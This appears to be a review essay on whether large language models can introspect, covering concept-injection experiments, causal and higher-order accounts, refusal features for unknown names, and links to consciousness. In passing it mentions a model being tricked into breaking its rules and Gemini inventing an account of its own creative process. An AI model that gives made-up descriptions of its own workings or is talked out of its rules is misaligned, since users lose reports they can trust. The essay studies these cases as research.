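Aoki and colleagues built a test in which the text alone gives an outsider no useful information. They borrowed the design from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. A model had to write the same sentence 50 times and received a score each time. Usually, a probe calculated the score from a property of the model's hidden states, such as how positive they were. Nothing in the conversation revealed what the score measured. Four models showed no reliable control over it.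 On sentences with a neutral tone, their hidden states drifted towards "positive" whether the experimenters rewarded positive states, rewarded negative ones or gave random scores. But this was a test of control, which may be harder than awareness, just as people can feel their heartbeat without being able to slow it.

### A report with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require less. They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report, even if an outsider could have reached the same conclusion.

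They give one example that fails and one that passes. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, and was most likely imitating how people describe writing. In the second, Gemini wrote a strange sentence at a high temperature, reasoned that the imagery was unconventional, and correctly concluded that its temperature was high. The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the conclusion. Song and colleagues wrote their paper in response to this second example, and the man with the thermometer is their objection to it.

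The argument for requiring a cause is that an accurate report can be true by luck or by rote. Lindsey, who injected concepts into Claude's hidden states, uses a stricter version with four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claiming to know something that the model doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
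| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's own text | Noticing from its earlier replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | Ending the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" only because an injection favours that word |

Gemini's temperature report fails the internality criterion. *Introspection in LLMs* argues that the criterion is too strict, because a model that can't write anything down has to do all its thinking in one pass through its layers, and people don't have that limit. On this view, the difficulty of separating direct knowledge from inference is a measurement problem and shouldn't determine what counts as introspection. The objection has some force, but dropping the criterion altogether would readmit cases like the thermometer.

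The natural test of this account is to change the state and see whether the report changes, but whatever changes the state can also affect the report without acting through the state. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) give the example of training a model to take risks, which might also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking". The model would then report its attitude correctly, but it would give the same report even if it stopped being risk-seeking. They compare this to a person who has read that people rely on a certain mental shortcut and correctly guesses that they are using it, without noticing themselves do so.

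Morris and Plunkett argued that Lindsey's experiment avoids the problem when the model reports an injection. A vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it has no obvious way to produce that report directly. They later added a note that this argument might not hold.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the causal link in the model's structure instead. They repeated the experiment with imaginary people's preferences on Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated strongly with the hidden preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included any reports.

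The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reporter. They estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, with 0.08. This suggests that accurate reporters use some of the same internal mechanisms for both tasks. The test doesn't require checking what the model reports.

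If the same stored information causes both a model's choices and its description of itself, that is evidence against a memorised description, but it may not be enough for introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* considers a model that stores something like "the assistant likes risks" and uses it both to choose and to describe itself. A model writing dialogue for Spider-Man could do the same with what it knows about Spider-Man's values, without examining its own. The essay concludes that this mechanism "doesn't look like introspection", whereas Atkinson and colleagues would count the shared cause as evidence of grounding. A causal account has to specify which causal routes count, and so far its supporters have done this mainly by ruling some out.

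The account applies when the model itself declines, hedges or states its confidence, but not directly to a probe's prediction.

### A state about another state

Singh and colleagues argue that a report can be private and well grounded without being introspective. A language model uses its hidden states for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, but nobody thinks it is introspecting about those states when it does so. Singh and colleagues therefore require a second-order representation, a state that represents another state.

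They illustrate the difference with a simple rule. Suppose that injecting a concept makes a hidden state's norm (the vector's overall size) unusually large. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds a threshold. The rule would be accurate, its output would depend on the internal state, and someone who saw only the prompt couldn't match it. But it would have no concept of an altered activation, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without any concept of fire.

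In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey made a related demand, which he called the job description challenge. Calling something a representation should explain something that a description of its causes and effects leaves out. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms. Saying the strip represents the temperature adds little to this description unless the system uses the strip as a stand-in for it. Similarly, a feature that triggers the words "I don't know" needn't represent the model's ignorance.

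Lindsey sought indirect evidence for second-order representations by asking the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought, rather than what it was thinking about. Answering "yes" seems to require a further step, but a detector of anything unusual could supply it, as Singh and colleagues propose. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) fits that explanation. It argues that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and that they often guess common words.

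Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest three kinds of evidence, none conclusive: that the state generalises to whatever it is supposed to be about, that later processing uses it as information about the model, and that experimenters can separate it from the cue that usually triggers it. For the norm rule, experimenters could look at cases with a high norm and no injection, and cases with an injection and a normal norm.

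The lack of a test is a serious weakness, because skeptics can answer any positive result by saying that a first-order mechanism might have produced it, as happened with Hampton's monkeys. The requirement is also a poor guide to usefulness, since a model that stopped inventing facts because of a simple threshold would be just as valuable to its users.

### No inner access at all

All the accounts so far either treat use of the question as somewhat suspect or look for a route from an inner state to a report. Some philosophers deny that people know their own minds by looking inward.

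Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others, largely from what they say and do. Peter Carruthers similarly holds in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people attribute thoughts to themselves through the same inferences they use to interpret others. Comșa and Shanahan base their definition on accounts of this type, so they accept a model that draws conclusions from its own sentence.

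Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, not about your own mind. Alex Byrne develops this idea in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), arguing that you can find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of asking a language model whether it would answer "yes" if asked whether Lincoln was the 14th US president. The model only has to consider whether he was.

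If either approach is right, a model can use the question and still have self-knowledge. Evans and Byrne would expect a model to learn what it believes by thinking about the question, so subtracting everything another reader could learn from the question might remove the process they describe. Ryle and Carruthers would expect a well-informed observer to do about as well as the model, so a tie wouldn't be evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge.

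These views also weaken Seo and colleagues' objection to SelfAware. If a model considers whether humans are alone in the universe, finds the question unsettled and replies that it doesn't know, it has learned something true about itself. But the dataset still can't show whether a model recognises gaps particular to its own knowledge.

The test for this family of views is whether the model's descriptions of its beliefs match what it asserts and does in other situations. The difficulty is that a model can believe something without knowing it. A model that considers where Obama was born and concludes Chicago can truthfully report that belief. But if it also claims to know his birthplace, it is wrong, and reconsidering the question will only lead it back to Chicago.

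A person who tries to answer a question can sometimes tell that they don't know the answer because nothing comes to mind. This is harder for a language model, which always has a most probable next word. It needs another sign that it doesn't know, such as a low probability or a signal that it doesn't recognise a name. Even an account of self-knowledge without inner access may therefore need an internal signal to explain how a model could say "I don't know" at the right times.

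Singh and colleagues object to the claim that models can inspect their own hidden states. They accept that self-interpretation is easier to establish than this kind of introspection.

### A name the model does not recognise

Ferrando and colleagues invented a basketball player named Wilson Brown, and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B correctly declines to say when he was born. A feature that responds to unknown names influences such refusals. They found this feature in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training made use of an existing signal. Features of this kind were also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

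Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises it, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that response. The model can therefore decline when a name is unfamiliar without a separate signal for unfamiliarity.

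The five accounts lead to different verdicts on Gemma's refusal:

| Account | Does the refusal show self-knowledge? | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What the question leaves over | Partly. Any reader can see that a name is unusual, but not which unusual names Gemma has learned | A baseline that already knows how famous each name is |
| An advantage over outsiders | Only if no outsider does as well at the same cost | Predictions from cheap public sources, or from models trained on other text |
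| A report with the right cause | Probably, for not recognising Brown, but less clearly for not knowing his birth date | Making the model forget a name and seeing whether it starts to decline |
| A state about another state | Not on present evidence | Cases where familiarity and knowledge come apart |
| No inner access | Yes, if Gemma considered the question and found no answer | Whether the refusal depends on the fact requested or only on the name |

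In Cheang and colleagues' study of Llama, Wikipedia page views were nearly as good as the best probe at detecting unassociated errors. Page views are a relevant comparison under the computation criterion because looking up a count takes almost no computation compared with running a model. So most of the probe's performance on these errors required no privileged access, and a slightly better public measure of fame might have matched the probe.

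On the causal account, we should judge a refusal separately from the reason given for it. One typical refusal that Ferrando and colleagues searched for was "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". But answering a question about a basketball player's birth year doesn't require real-time information. If Gemma declines because it doesn't recognise the name but cites a lack of current data, the refusal has an appropriate cause and the explanation is wrong. A test that counts only refusals would not detect the wrong explanation.

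In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) used 200 examples from the dataset PopQA to locate neurons, mostly in early layers, that respond selectively to particular people and things. Suppressing an entity's neurons produced amnesia specific to that entity. This technique could provide a better test, in which an experimenter asks about the same person before and after removing the model's access to what it has learned about them. The question, its topic and the person's fame would stay the same. If the model answered before and declined afterwards, its refusal would depend on something about the model that a baseline using only the question could not capture.

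Even that result would not show that Gemma represents its own ignorance. The neurons might feed a familiarity signal that makes refusal more likely, much like the norm rule. Better tests would use familiar names with unknown answers, or unfamiliar names with answers the model can guess. For a famous person whose birth date the model never learned, a signal about knowledge should indicate ignorance despite the familiar name. For the question "What was the surname of Wilson Brown's father?", "Brown" is a good guess even though the model has never encountered Wilson Brown. A model that answered this question but declined to give his birth date would be closer to judging what it can answer than one that declined both, which would be responding to the name.

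The feature's position matters for Evans and Byrne's view because the feature is active at the name, before the word "born", so it can't depend on a failed attempt to recall the birth date. The feature could still influence a later attempt, so the refusal might reflect both an unfamiliar name and a failure to recall the date.

### Consciousness and moral status

People can usually reflect on what they are conscious of, so introspection and consciousness seem closely connected in humans. Evidence that a model monitors itself can therefore look like evidence that it is conscious or deserves moral consideration.

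*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others, used scientific theories of consciousness to draw up a list of indicators to look for in AI systems. One indicator, taken from higher-order theories, is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. These theories hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The indicator is close to what Singh and colleagues require, but a detector that predicts wrong answers provides little evidence of it, because such detectors concern recalled facts rather than perception, and the monitoring would have to happen in the model itself, not in a probe that an experimenter has trained. No single indicator on the list is meant to settle whether a system is conscious.

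Also in 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed making models' statements about themselves more informative by training them to accurately answer questions that experimenters can check, such as questions about their abilities and internal processes. They hoped this would produce a general ability to introspect that extends to morally important questions, including ones about experiences and preferences, where nobody can check the answers directly.

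Comșa and Shanahan doubt that such an ability would be easy to interpret, because researchers might find that a model answers well but be unable to trace how its internal states cause its answers. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* questions whether the ability would generalise at all. Different parts of a model can learn to extract different information, so training it to report one kind of state may not help it report another. By this reasoning, even if a model judged perfectly which facts it knew, that would not be evidence that it could reliably report whether it suffers.

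The same essay raises the problem of whose state a report describes. Models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, in which "I" refers to someone other than the model. If a model continues an online discussion in which a user describes their mental images, the description needn't have anything to do with the model. According to the essay, there is no strong reason to assume that a model treats the "I" in a chatbot's replies any differently.

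A report can also be introspective without any experience of introspecting. The essay describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mental processes but has no feeling of observing them. It leaves open whether such guessing counts as introspection.

Some researchers study introspection in language models without claiming that the models are conscious. Lindsey does not try to establish whether AI systems have subjective experience or human-like self-awareness, and warns that the abilities found in Claude may not have the philosophical significance they have in people. Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection covers the reasoning that leads to a report about an internal state, but not what the state feels like. They write "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying consciousness, and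 they presume that Gemini had no conscious experience when it judged its temperature correctly.
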